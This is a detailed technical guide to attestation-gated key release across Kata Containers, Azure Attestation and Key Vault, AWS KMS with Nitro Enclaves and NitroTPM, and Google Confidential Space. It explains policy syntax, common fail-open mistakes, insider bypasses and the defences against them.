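In CVE-2026-64676, the agent carried out two commands without checking the policy, so even a policy that refused everything could not block them. NVD's *CVE-2026-64676 Detail* explains that the developers added these commands as part of a feature for managing the guest's memory and left out the authorisation check for both. The host could force the guest to move memory to disk or discard cached data, which slows the workload or makes it unavailable, but it could not read the memory or run code. Every version before 4.0.0 is affected if the feature is on, but it is off by default. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026), an entry from Spain's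 national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium, at 5.7. Kulke had warned the year before that, because Kata also serves users who don't need confidentiality, each new command in its interface might open a way into confidential guests.

Two weeks after NVD published that entry, Huber announced a flaw in `genpolicy` itself (*CVE-2026-77176*, 2026). The policies it generated did not check a container's mounts and storage strictly enough, so a hostile host could place its own content over sensitive locations in the guest. The Kata project scheduled the fix for version 4.1.0.

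None of these flaws would have shown up in the evidence. The guest would have matched its reference values, the resource policy would have released the key correctly, and the host could have attacked afterwards. The remedy depends on where the faulty code is. A fix to the agent changes the guest image, so the company has to replace the old reference value, as it would after a kernel patch. A fix to `genpolicy` doesn't change existing policies, so the company has to regenerate them, replace the init-data and withdraw the old hash from its release rule, even if the guest's measurements all stay the same.

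## How do Azure Attestation and Azure Key Vault divide the decision?

Trustee keeps its attestation policy and resource policy in one installation, while Microsoft Azure puts the equivalent policies in two services. Azure Attestation, the verifier, appraises the evidence under a policy written in the service's own language and signs an attestation token. Azure Key Vault, the key service, then tests that token against a release policy attached to the key. Different people can manage the two policies, and a reviewer who reads only one can easily misjudge which workloads get the key.

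### Claim rules

In Azure Attestation, a claim has a type (its name), an issuer, and a value, which is a Boolean, an integer or a string. Microsoft's *Claim and claim rules* lists three issuers: `AttestationService` for claims the service derived from the evidence, `AttestationPolicy` for claims the policy created, and `CustomClaim` for claims added by the client requesting the token.

A rule has conditions on the left of an arrow and an action on the right:

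```
[type=="secureboot", value==true, issuer=="AttestationService"] => permit();
```

A condition in brackets holds if at least one claim matches everything inside the brackets. Conditions joined with `&&` must all hold. The language has no "or" between conditions, so an alternative needs a second rule with the same action. For example, when the author of an SGX program changes signing keys, Microsoft recommends one `permit` rule for the old key and another for the new one until the change is complete. A rule with nothing to the left of the arrow always applies. Microsoft's samples also put an exclamation mark before a condition, which then holds if no claim matches.

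| Action | Effect | Allowed in |
|---|---|---|
| `permit()` | Lets evaluation continue to the issuance rules | Authorisation rules |
| `deny()` | Stops evaluation before the issuance rules | Authorisation rules |
| `add(...)` | Creates a claim that later rules can read | Both sections |
| `issue(...)` | Creates a claim that later rules can read, and puts it in the token | Issuance rules |
| `issueproperty(...)` | Sets a property of the token, such as how long it is valid | Issuance rules |

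A condition tests only the properties it lists. The opening example in Microsoft's *How to author an attestation policy* permits any machine with a `secureBootEnabled` claim from the service, even if the claim's value is false. A later example on the same page adds `value==true`.

Omitting the issuer from a condition is also risky. Many of Microsoft's samples omit it and still match the service's own claims, so a condition without an issuer evidently accepts claims from any source. A client that can add a `secureboot` claim with the value true can satisfy such a condition whatever the evidence contains. *Claim and claim rules* doesn't rule this out, so a careful author names the issuer in every condition.

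### One policy, four machines

Azure Attestation evaluates the authorisation rules first. If they don't permit the request, it returns a `PolicyEvaluationError` and no token. The issuance rules run only if the authorisation rules permit the request, and Microsoft states that they cannot make an attestation fail. They can only add claims or leave them out. Intel Trust Authority, by contrast, issues a token by default even when a machine fails the customer's policy.

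The following policy is for a confidential virtual machine. Its first claim records whether debuggers are disabled, and its second records whether secure boot is on.

```
version=1.0;
authorizationrules
{
    [type=="x-ms-azurevm-debuggersdisabled", value==false,
     issuer=="AttestationService"] => deny();
    [type=="secureboot", value==true,
     issuer=="AttestationService"] => permit();
};
issuancerules
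{
    c:[type=="secureboot", issuer=="AttestationService"]
        => issue(type="boot-checked", value=c.value);
    [type=="boot-checked", value==true, issuer=="AttestationPolicy"]
        => issue(type="model-server", value=true);
};
```

Suppose both claims are true. The first rule checks for a `debuggersdisabled` claim with the value false, finds none and does nothing. The second finds `secureboot` and permits the request. The third labels the matching claim `c` and copies its value into a new claim called `boot-checked`. The fourth reads `boot-checked` and issues `model-server`. If the last two rules were swapped, the rule for `model-server` would run before `boot-checked` existed, so the token would lack `model-server` and no error would appear.

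| `debuggersdisabled` | `secureboot` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | Token with `model-server` |
| true | false | No token, because nothing permits the request |
| false | true | No token, because of the `deny` rule |
| missing | true | **Token with `model-server`** |

In the case shown in the last row, the policy fails open because the `deny` rule only acts when a claim matches, so a missing claim doesn't trigger it. Replacing the `deny` rule with a second condition for the permit, `debuggersdisabled` with `value==true`, fixes this.

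The same weakness appears in a real policy that Edgeless Systems wrote for Constellation, its software for running Kubernetes clusters on confidential virtual machines. Each of the policy's five active rules denies a machine if a particular claim is false, and the policy ends with an unconditional permit, so a machine with none of the five claims would pass. This does no harm as long as Azure Attestation always produces all five, but renaming a claim would silently disable its check. A sixth rule, for secure boot, is commented out in the published code, under a note that Constellation's command-line tool edits that line. The policy also relies on a `deny` outweighing a later `permit`, as the third row of the table does.

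Users can test a draft SGX policy by sending its text with an attestation request. Microsoft warns that the resulting token is unsecured, so no key service should accept it.

### What version 1.2 adds

A version 1.0 policy can read only the claims that the service has prepared. The service also keeps the evidence itself as JSON, which a version 1.2 policy can search with queries in a language called JmesPath. The example below, adapted from Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation policy for TPM endpoint*, accepts a machine only if register 0 of its TPM has the expected value, which is shortened here.

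```
version=1.2;
authorizationrules
{
    c:[type=="pcrs", issuer=="AttestationService"]
        => add(type="pcr0ok", value=JsonToClaimValue(JmesPath(c.value,
           "PCRs[? Index == `0`].Digests.SHA256 | @[0] == '4c83'")));
    [type=="pcr0ok", value==true, issuer=="AttestationPolicy"] => permit();
};
issuancerules { };
```

The query selects the register with index 0 and compares its digest with the expected one. `JsonToClaimValue` turns the result into a Boolean claim, which the next rule tests. Microsoft's version checks registers 0 to 3 in the same way and permits the machine only if all four match.

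Version 1.2 also adds configuration rules, which control how the service treats the evidence. If `require_valid_aik_cert` is true, as it is by default, the service requires a valid certificate for the key that the TPM signs with. `required_pcr_mask` sets which registers the TPM's signed report must include, and the default is all 24. Relaxing either setting weakens every rule that runs afterwards, as with the settings in NVIDIA's evidence policy.

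Both configuration rules apply only to TPMs and to virtualization-based security (VBS), a Windows feature that uses the hypervisor to isolate part of a machine's memory. Microsoft's version 1.2 samples are also for these two types, while its SGX samples and the Constellation policy use version 1.0. *How to author an attestation policy* still lists 1.0 as the only supported version. Anyone writing a policy for confidential virtual machines should therefore test a JmesPath query before relying on it.

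Microsoft publishes rules that derive claims from the boot log. Most set a claim to its unfavourable value when the log contains nothing relevant, so `secureBootEnabled` becomes false. But `notSafeMode` and `notWinPE`, which should show that Windows started normally, become true when there is no evidence. That may be right if Windows records safe mode and WinPE only when they are in use, but a policy that relies on the two claims still treats missing evidence as a pass.

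### A policy attached to the key

Azure calls its attestation-based release Secure Key Release and offers it in Key Vault Premium and Managed HSM. Both keep keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device designed to use keys without revealing them. The owner marks a key as exportable when creating it and attaches a release policy in JSON. Certificates and secrets, Key Vault's term for free-form values, cannot have such a policy. The company with the model weights could instead create an RSA key in the HSM, use its public half to encrypt the key that protects the weights, and let Key Vault release the private half to approved machines.

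Microsoft's basic policy for a confidential virtual machine has this form, with capitals in place of the long names:

```
{
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "authority": "ISSUER",
      "allOf": [
        {"claim": "TEE.TYPE", "equals": "sevsnpvm"},
        {"claim": "TEE.STATUS", "equals": "azure-compliant-cvm"}
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The authority is the issuer whose tokens Key Vault accepts for the key. Here `ISSUER` is the web address of a verifier that Microsoft runs in western Europe. `TEE` stands for `x-ms-isolation-tee`, an object in the token, and `TYPE` and `STATUS` stand for two claims inside it, `x-ms-attestation-type` and `x-ms-compliance-status`. `allOf` requires every condition to hold, and `anyOf` requires at least one. A dot separates the name of an object from the name of a claim inside it. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy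 grammar*, a condition on a missing claim counts as unmet, so a mistyped name causes a refusal. Conditions cannot test the items in a list or compare one claim with another.

An authority can have `allOf` or `anyOf` directly under it, but not both side by side. The grammar allows one to be nested inside the other at deeper levels, but Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, an older page, says that nesting is not yet possible. A policy author can avoid nesting by listing the same authority more than once, since the outermost `anyOf` accepts a token that satisfies any entry. For example, to accept either of two versions of a program, the policy can have one entry for program A with version 2 and another for program A with version 3.

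The documentation is also inconsistent about comparisons. The formal grammar includes `greater`, `less` and several others, but the accompanying text allows only `equals`. One sample in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* uses `greater` to require a minimum version, and another starts with `allOf`, which the grammar does not permit. A policy that starts with `anyOf` and uses only `equals` for comparisons is consistent with every version of the documentation.

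A condition must also match the token's layout. A confidential virtual machine can obtain a token in which the top-level `x-ms-attestation-type` is `azurevm` and `sevsnpvm` appears one level down, inside `x-ms-isolation-tee`. Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token* shows another Azure format, which has `sevsnpvm` at the top level. Tokens in one layout fail a release policy written for the other, so policy writers should start from a token that their own machine has obtained.

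### From token to encrypted key

Before the first release, an administrator gives the virtual machine a managed identity, an account that Azure maintains for it, and grants that account one permission in Key Vault, `release`. The sequence below follows Microsoft's example for an AMD machine.

1. Software in the guest sends its evidence to Azure Attestation and receives a token, valid for eight hours.
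2. The guest asks Azure for an access token that proves its managed identity.
3. It calls the release operation for the key and sends both tokens.
4. Key Vault compares the attestation token's `iss` claim, which names the issuer, with the authorities in the release policy. The issuer's name also leads to the public keys for checking the token's signature.
5. Key Vault tests the conditions listed under that authority. In the example, the machine is of type `sevsnpvm` and its compliance status is `azure-compliant-cvm`, so both hold.
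6. Key Vault looks for a wrapping key in the token's `x-ms-runtime.keys` list and takes the first RSA key marked for encryption. Here it is called `TpmEphemeralEncryptionKey`. The token has a second list of keys inside `x-ms-isolation-tee`, which Key Vault ignores.
7. Key Vault encrypts the requested key for that wrapping key and returns it in a signed reply. A field called `key_hsm` contains the ciphertext and the name of the wrapping key.
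8. The guest decrypts the key with the private half of the wrapping key.

Key Vault does not receive the evidence, so it depends on Azure Attestation to confirm that the wrapping key belongs to the attested machine. For SGX, Microsoft explains that the verifier hashes the data containing the public keys and compares the result with a field in the hardware-signed evidence.

The access token prevents somebody else's confidential virtual machine from obtaining the company's key. That machine might satisfy every attestation condition, but it has no permission to release the key. This protection works only while the company's Azure accounts are secure, because an administrator can grant the same permission to another machine.

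As with Trustee, tightening the appraisal policy affects only new tokens, so a machine can keep using an old one for up to eight hours. The release policy cannot require a fresh nonce, because it compares claims only with fixed values. To stop releases at once, the company has to change the release policy, disable the key or withdraw the machine's permission.

### When every machine gets a token

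Several of Microsoft's sample policies for TPMs have one authorisation rule, `=> permit();`. In the simplest of them, an issuance rule checks six claims, including secure boot and boot debugging, and issues `PlatformAttested` with the value true if all six are true. A machine that fails one of these checks still gets a signed token, but without `PlatformAttested`, so whoever reads the token has to check whether the claim is there.

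Key Vault releases keys only to hardware-based TEEs, so this TPM sample cannot guard a key by itself. A customer could easily write a policy for confidential virtual machines in the same style, however. Who gets the key then depends on both policies:

| Appraisal policy | Release policy | Which genuine TEEs with permission get the key |
|---|---|---|
| Permits all, issues `PlatformAttested` to sound machines | Requires only the type of TEE | **All of them** |
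| Permits all, issues `PlatformAttested` to sound machines | Also requires `PlatformAttested` to be true | Sound machines |
| Permits only sound machines | Requires only the type of TEE | Sound machines |

The first combination can arise even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. The person who writes the appraisal policy expects the key service to read the result, while the person who writes the release policy assumes that only sound machines can get a token.

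In the third combination, loosening the authorisation rules makes every key that relies on this verifier available to more machines, without any change in Key Vault. In the second, the equivalent edit is to the rule that issues `PlatformAttested`. A company can combine strict authorisation rules with a release policy that repeats the most important checks on the hardware's own claims.

### Who controls the named authority

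Azure Attestation works through providers, each with its own address and policy. Microsoft runs a shared provider in every region where the service operates, with a default policy that customers cannot change. Customers can also create their own providers and write the policies for them. A release policy can name either kind of provider.

A customer-run provider opens a way around the release policy. Suppose that the key to the weights trusts the company's own provider and requires `PlatformAttested`. An employee who can edit the provider's policy, but not the key's, could replace it with this one:

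```
version=1.0;
authorizationrules { => permit(); };
issuancerules { => issue(type="PlatformAttested", value=true); };
```

The employee then starts a confidential virtual machine with software of their choice and receives a token with the required claim. Key Vault cannot detect that the claim does not depend on the evidence. Inside the policy engine, the claim's issuer is `AttestationPolicy`, but Microsoft's sample tokens contain only claim names and values, not each claim's issuer. Issuing a claim that does not depend on the evidence is also an ordinary use of the policy language. *How to author an attestation policy* has an issuance rule that gives every permitted machine a `SecurityLevelValue` of 100.

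The attack therefore works for any claim name the customer has invented. It is less clear whether a policy could also forge the service's own claims, such as `x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata`. Microsoft's *Claim sets* lists the names the service generates but doesn't describe any as reserved. Microsoft's TPM samples issue `aikValidated` and `secureBootEnabled`, which are also names of claims the service prepares, so some reuse is normal. None of those samples issues a claim whose name starts with `x-ms-`, and the documentation doesn't explain whether the service would reject such a claim, use it in place of its own or include both.

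Claims inside `x-ms-isolation-tee` look harder to forge than top-level claims, because a claim's value must be a Boolean, an integer or a string, so a version 1.0 policy has no obvious way to build a nested object. A customer who depends on this should test it with a key that protects no real data. Until Microsoft documents a restriction, it is prudent to assume that whoever controls a provider's policy can issue any top-level claim.

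An employee attempting this attack must still pass two checks. First, Azure Attestation examines the evidence itself, even under a custom policy. For SGX, it checks that the signature traces back to Intel and that the platform meets Azure's security baseline. The employee therefore needs a real TEE, though anyone with an Azure account can rent one. Second, the employee needs permission to release the key, either directly or through a machine that already has that permission.

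The second check is weaker in companies with broad administrator roles. Microsoft's Attestation Contributor role lets a user edit a provider's policy, but so do the Owner and Contributor roles for the whole subscription. An administrator who can also edit the key's release policy doesn't need the attack. The attack matters most where the company has deliberately put different people in charge of the two policies, or has made the release policy immutable and believes that this settles who can get the key.

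One defence is already in the token. The claim `x-ms-policy-hash` identifies the appraisal policy that the provider applied, and the release policy can require a particular value:

```
{"claim": "x-ms-policy-hash", "equals": "wm9m"}
```

The value, shortened here, is a hash of the encoded policy text. If the employee replaces the policy, the hash changes and Key Vault rejects the token. None of Microsoft's published release examples includes this condition. With it, every legitimate edit to the appraisal policy also requires an edit to the release policy of every key that relies on it, which is impossible where the release policy is immutable. The defence would also fail if a policy could issue its own `x-ms-policy-hash`, which depends on the unanswered question about reserved names. Providers can also be set to accept only signed policies, which gives the employee a separate obstacle.

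Alternatively, the release policy can name Microsoft's shared attestation provider and test the hardware's measurements directly. Only Microsoft, and not the company's own staff, can then influence the verdict.

To limit its own influence, Microsoft runs the critical parts of Azure Attestation, including policy evaluation and token signing, inside an SGX enclave, a protected area within a program. The certificates for the token-signing keys include evidence from that enclave. A relying party can check that this evidence is valid and covers the signing key, and can compare the enclave's signer with a value that customers request through Azure support. These checks can detect an impostor or an operator who has replaced the service with unsigned code. They don't show what the code does, and Microsoft writes and signs that code. A Key Vault release policy has no field for these checks, so only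 customers who process tokens with their own software can perform them.

Key Vault may also accept verifiers other than Azure Attestation. The grammar page allows any attestation server that issues tokens with the expected structure, publishes its signing keys in a standard way, and has certificates from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. According to the older Secure Key Release page, only Azure Attestation is accepted. If a company names another server, that server's operator can sign whatever claims the key requires, without any hardware. A DigiCert certificate helps Key Vault identify the server but does not show that the claims it signs are true.

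### What "azure-compliant-cvm" delegates

The most influential condition in the basic release policy, which requires `x-ms-compliance-status` to be `azure-compliant-cvm`, is also the least precise. Microsoft says this value means the service can attest that the machine is "a compliant Azure confidential virtual machine." *Claim sets* doesn't list `x-ms-compliance-status`, and neither page defines compliance by measurement or patch level. A customer who requires this value lets Microsoft decide which firmware is acceptable, and Microsoft can change that decision without a change to the release policy.

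This delegation has practical advantages. A customer who required an exact firmware measurement would lose access to the key each time Microsoft updated the firmware of its confidential machines, until somebody approved the new value. Most customers also have no independent way to judge a firmware hash. But one reason to use confidential computing is to avoid trusting the cloud provider, and under this policy the provider supplies the firmware, approves it, signs the attestation result and holds the key.

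The claim also covers less of the machine than its name suggests. An Azure confidential virtual machine starts with a paravisor, a layer of Microsoft software that runs inside the protected machine beneath the customer's operating system and contains a virtual TPM. The processor's signed report covers the paravisor and the UEFI firmware. According to Microsoft, measurements of the operating system appear only in the virtual TPM's registers. Microsoft's description of `azure-compliant-cvm` includes no requirement that the customer's kernel match an expected value. A company that uses the basic policy should therefore assume that a virtual machine with a modified kernel would still receive the key if it has permission to request it.

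Azure performs a similar check whenever a confidential virtual machine boots. Azure Attestation appraises the firmware, and Key Vault or Managed HSM then releases the keys that unlock the virtual TPM's state and the disk. If the hardware fails attestation, the disk stays locked. However, Microsoft describes the process as opaque to the user, and the customer sees neither the token nor the rule, so this check does not replace the customer's own release policy.

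### Requiring one's own measurements

Which measurement to require depends on the type of workload. Microsoft's release examples use all but one of the claims below.

| Workload | Claim | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX program | `x-ms-sgx-mrenclave` | The exact code | Nothing in the code, but the value changes with every build |
| SGX program | `x-ms-sgx-mrsigner` | The key that signed the program | Which of the signer's programs is running, and in which version |
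| Containers in Azure Container Instances | `x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata` | The Rego policy that lists the permitted containers | The guest system underneath them |
| AMD confidential virtual machine | `x-ms-sevsnpvm-launchmeasurement` (not in the examples) | Microsoft's paravisor and firmware | The operating system and applications |
| Confidential virtual machine | `x-ms-azurevm-vmid` | One particular virtual machine | All the software on it |

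For SGX, Microsoft recommends checking the signer because the exact measurement changes often. The policy should also require the program's product ID and a recent security version. Otherwise, an attacker could run an old, vulnerable program from the same signer and obtain the key. One published example is described as accepting either the right signer or the right measurement, but it lists them under `allOf`, which requires both.

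The company uses the `hostdata` condition to control which containers can run. This condition serves the same purpose as the init-data hash in Confidential Containers. Microsoft's example combines it with the status `azure-compliant-uvm`, which leaves approval of the guest system to Microsoft.

A confidential virtual machine is the hardest case. In Microsoft's sample token, `x-ms-azurevm-attested-pcrs` lists the registers from 0 to 7 that the TPM reported, but the token doesn't include their values. Even if it did, a release policy could not search a list. The company can still require some of the individual results:

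```
{"claim": "secureboot", "equals": true},
{"claim": "x-ms-azurevm-kerneldebug-enabled", "equals": false},
{"claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable", "equals": false},
{"claim": "x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-sevsnpvm-launchmeasurement", "equals": "ad6d"}
```

These conditions rule out debugging and fix the version of Microsoft's firmware. Secure boot limits the machine to software with an accepted signature, but many kernels have one, including some that the company has never approved.

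To require a specific kernel, a verifier has to compare the register values. A customer-run provider could do this with a JmesPath query, like the one for register 0 above, if the query works for this type of machine. The company would then need the protections for customer-run providers, because the decision is in that provider's policy.

The other option is to check the raw evidence with independent software. Microsoft documents the format, and the check proceeds as follows:

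1. Verify that the processor's report has a signature that leads back to AMD or Intel.
2. Hash the accompanying list of runtime claims and compare the result with the `report_data` field in the report.
3. Take the virtual TPM's public signing key, `HCLAkPub`, from that list.
4. Use it to verify the TPM's signed report of its registers, including the nonce.
5. Compare the registers with the values for the approved kernel, and the report's launch measurement with the approved firmware.

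The company can connect such a verifier to its own key broker, or to Key Vault if Key Vault accepts the verifier's tokens. Azure Attestation then has no part in the decision, but the company still has to trust the paravisor. The virtual TPM runs inside the paravisor, so a flawed paravisor could report false register values under a valid signature. For this reason, Edgeless Systems counts Azure's closed-source firmware among the components that Constellation's users have to trust. It also notes that Microsoft has since announced OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor, which could allow customers to inspect the code behind the launch measurement they approve.

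## How do AWS and Google Cloud tie a key to an attested workload?

Azure Key Vault relies on a verifier's token about the evidence, but the Key Management Service (KMS) of Amazon Web Services (AWS) checks the signed evidence itself. It compares the measurements with conditions in the key's access policy and encrypts its reply to the attested machine's wrapping key. Google Cloud, like Azure, uses a separate verifier, but the workload exchanges its attestation token for an ordinary cloud credential, and the key service checks only that credential. Anyone who holds the credential can use it.

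### What an enclave's registers record

A Nitro Enclave is a small virtual machine that a customer splits off from a rented AWS server, called the parent instance. The enclave has no disk or network connection of its own, so all its traffic passes through the parent. AWS's hypervisor keeps the parent out of the enclave's memory and signs the evidence, which AWS calls an attestation document. The customer therefore trusts AWS for the memory isolation and signing that a TDX customer trusts Intel for.

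The attestation document can include the enclave's wrapping key, and it contains PCRs, which resemble a TPM's registers. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six PCRs. Two of them concern the parent instance, and one of those two covers its Identity and Access Management (IAM) role, the identity the instance uses to call other AWS services.

| Register | What it records | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
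| PCR0 | The whole enclave image | Any new build with different contents |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and boot files | A kernel update |
| PCR2 | The application | An application update |
| PCR3 | The parent's IAM role | A parent with another role |
| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | Any other parent |
| PCR8 | The certificate that signed the image | A new certificate |

The build tool prints PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2, and also PCR8 if the image is signed. The customer calculates the other two. For the role, the formula is:

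PCR3 = SHA-384(48 zero bytes, full name of the role)

A key policy refers to each register through a condition key, such as `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR3`. `kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384` is another name for the PCR0 key. AWS recommends using PCR3 and PCR8 together because neither changes with a new release. But a policy that checks only those two also accepts every older image signed with the same certificate, including images with known bugs. The certificate's expiry date roughly limits this, because the command that starts an enclave fails after that date.

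### One Decrypt call

Suppose the company encrypts its model weights with a data key and has KMS encrypt that data key under a KMS key, which never leaves the service. It stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key together. The KMS key has this policy, adapted from AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, with `ROLE` in place of the role's full name and a shortened hash:

```
{"Statement": [{
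  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "ROLE"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "7fb5"
  }}
}]}
```

1. The enclave creates a key pair and asks the hypervisor for an attestation document that includes the public half.
2. It sends KMS a `Decrypt` request with the encrypted data key, using the credentials of the parent's role. The document goes into a parameter named `Recipient`, along with the name of the wrapping algorithm, for which AWS accepts only `RSAES_OAEP_SHA_256`.
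3. KMS checks the document's signature. Customers cannot sign documents with a certificate of their own, according to AWS.
4. KMS looks for a statement that denies the request and finds none.
5. It then looks for one that allows the request. The role and the operation match, and PCR0 in the document is `7fb5`, so the statement applies.
6. KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key, and returns it in a field named `CiphertextForRecipient`. The usual `Plaintext` field is empty.
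7. The enclave unwraps the data key and decrypts the weights.

If an intruder on the parent instance sends the same request without `Recipient`, the condition has nothing to compare, so the statement doesn't apply and the rule fails closed. Someone who starts the same image under another account is refused too, because the role doesn't match even though PCR0 does. Roles also separate a company's own enclaves. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, the documentation of an open project that unlocks a master key inside enclaves, requires a separate role for each cluster, because two clusters with the same image and role could decrypt each other's secrets.

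KMS accepts an attestation document with five operations: `Decrypt`, `DeriveSharedSecret`, `GenerateDataKey`, `GenerateDataKeyPair` and `GenerateRandom`. According to AWS, KMS then encrypts the part of the response that it would normally return in plaintext. `GenerateDataKey` also returns a copy of the new key encrypted under the KMS key, for storage.

The wrapping doesn't show who sent the response, so the enclave has to check the identity of KMS, as a guest does with Trustee. The parent instance relays every message, so the TLS connection has to end inside the enclave. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) warns of both passive and active threats to the channel between the enclave and KMS, even though AWS runs both ends.

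### How another statement reopens access

One matching statement in a key policy is enough to allow an operation, just as one true body is enough to satisfy a Rego rule that has several. A matching statement that denies the operation overrides any that allow it. According to *AWS KMS Key Policies*, a practitioner's guide, KMS checks for explicit denials before it considers what the key policy, the account's IAM policies and any grants allow.

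AWS's default key policy is the most common way around the attestation condition above. AWS adds it when a customer creates a key without a policy. It gives the customer's account full access to the key and lets IAM policies grant that access to others. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* points out that any IAM administrator in the account can then write a policy that bypasses the condition, and an ordinary server with that permission receives the data key in plaintext.

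AWS publishes a policy with a single conditional statement and describes it as allowing "only trusted enclaves to decrypt the data". That is true if the statement is the whole policy, but not if the policy also contains the default statement. Deleting the default statement is also risky. Containment Chamber keeps it because, without it, an account that loses the key's administrator role would permanently lose control of the key.

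AWS suggests narrowing the default statement to allow everything except `Decrypt`. The narrowed statement still allows `ReEncrypt`, which moves data from one KMS key to another inside the service. An administrator could re-encrypt the data key under a KMS key of their own and then decrypt it with that key.

A denial is safer. Containment Chamber's policy contains a statement like this one, shown with a shorter list of operations:

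```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:GenerateDataKey",
             "kms:GenerateDataKeyPair", "kms:ReEncryptFrom"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"Null": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "true"
  }}
}
```

`Null` with the value `"true"` means that the condition key is absent, so KMS denies these operations to anyone who sends no enclave document, including the account's root user. However, the statement doesn't test which image the document describes. An administrator could give a new role permission to decrypt, start an enclave with software of their choice, and receive the data key wrapped for that enclave. To block this as well, the company can replace the condition:

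```
"Condition": {"StringNotEqualsIgnoreCase": {
  "kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384": "7fb5"
}}
```

A negated comparison with a missing value is undefined in Rego but true in AWS policies, so this denial covers both a missing document and an unapproved image. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the caller has a different role that an IAM policy allows to decrypt.

| Key policy | Approved enclave | Unapproved enclave | Ordinary server |
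|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional allow only | Wrapped key | Refused | Refused |
| Conditional allow and the default statement | Wrapped key | **Wrapped key** | **Plaintext key** |
| The same, with the `Null` denial | Wrapped key | **Wrapped key** | Refused |
| The same, with the `StringNotEqualsIgnoreCase` denial | Wrapped key | Refused | Refused |

Neither denial can include `Encrypt`. KMS doesn't accept an attestation document with that operation, so the denial would block everyone. As a result, anyone with permission to encrypt can prepare different weights that the enclave will decrypt without an error. Successful decryption therefore doesn't show that the data came from an approved source. If the origin of the weights matters, the enclave must also check a signature or hash.

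AWS tells customers to prepare data by calling `GenerateDataKey` from an ordinary client before they upload anything, but both deny statements block that call. The company can instead create the data key on its own computer and have KMS wrap it with `Encrypt`. Anyone with permission to edit the key policy can also remove the denials.

### Zeros from debug enclaves

A developer can start an enclave in debug mode to read its console from the parent instance. According to *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who’s Checking the Enclave?* by Prowler, a company that makes a cloud security scanner, debug mode also exposes the enclave's memory. If AWS reported the real hash of a debug enclave running the approved image, the enclave would satisfy the key policy even though the parent could read its secrets. AWS therefore reports zeros in place of the measurements, so the enclave can't satisfy a policy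 that requires the real hash.

AWS writes that attestation documents with zeros "can't be used for cryptographic attestation", but KMS evidently accepts them. Anjuna, which sells software for running applications in enclaves, begins its tutorial with a policy that requires PCR0 to be all zeros, so that a debug enclave can decrypt a test secret. If that policy statement remains in production, it lets any debug enclave with the right role decrypt data, whatever software the enclave runs.

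The sources disagree about which registers become zero in debug mode. AWS says all of them do, Anjuna says all except PCR3 and PCR4, and Prowler mentions only PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2. If Anjuna is right, a policy that tests only the parent's role (PCR3) and instance ID (PCR4) would accept a debug enclave. A company that relies on PCR3 and PCR8 can add a rule that denies requests in which PCR0 is all zeros. The rule blocks debug enclaves whether or not debug mode also clears PCR8.

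### Whole servers with NitroTPM

AWS extended attestation from enclaves to ordinary servers in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). The customer builds a machine image with known measurements, and a virtual TPM, NitroTPM, reports what the server booted. An enclave is designed to keep out the administrators of its parent server, but an ordinary server keeps out its own administrators only if its image allows no logins. The measurements show whether the server started from such an image.

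The condition keys have names like `kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4` and work with the same five operations, but the register numbers have different meanings. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes PCR4 as the hash of the boot program. In these images, that program contains the hashes of whatever it may load next. PCR12 covers the command line given to the program, and PCR7 covers the secure boot policy. A condition on PCR0 or PCR1 tests nothing, because AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update the early boot code.

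For a standard boot, a policy should require both PCR4 and PCR12. The expected PCR12 value in AWS's example is all zeros, which doesn't indicate debug mode here. AWS's tool for calculating the measurements left out PCR12 before version 1.1.0, according to a security advisory reproduced by Miggo. A key policy copied from the tool's output didn't check the command line, so somebody could have started the approved boot program with different options and still obtained the key.

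With secure boot, a policy can require PCR7 alone, which stays the same across updates, so old images also continue to pass until the company issues a new certificate and changes the policy. A deny rule written for enclaves, such as the one with `Null`, blocks every NitroTPM server because a NitroTPM document doesn't supply `ImageSha384`.

### From attestation token to Google credential

Google's Confidential Space runs a container in a confidential virtual machine, on an operating system image that Google maintains. It lets people pool data without trusting the machine's operator. Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* applies it to one company's model running on another company's machine. The exchange below follows Google Cloud's *Create your first Confidential Space environment*.

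1. A launcher program in the machine obtains an attestation token from Google's verifier, saves it in a file, and fetches a new one every hour.
2. The workload sends the token to Google's Security Token Service and names a workload identity pool, in which the data's owner has set rules for accepting outside identities.
3. The service evaluates the pool's condition over the claims in the token, which Google calls assertions.
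4. If the condition holds, the service returns an access token for an identity that includes chosen assertions, such as the hash of the container image.
5. The workload sends the access token and the encrypted data to Google's key service, Cloud KMS.
6. Cloud KMS checks whether the key's owner has allowed identities with that image hash to decrypt. If so, it returns the plaintext.

The condition is written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), in which a policy is one expression that must come out true. Google's example is:

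```
assertion.swname == 'CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE'
  && 'STABLE' in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
```

The first line requires Google's Confidential Space image. This line is necessary because a token can also have the value `GCE`. During a preview of TDX support, Intel issued such tokens to machines that had passed the hardware check but failed the comparison with reference values. The second line requires a supported production image.

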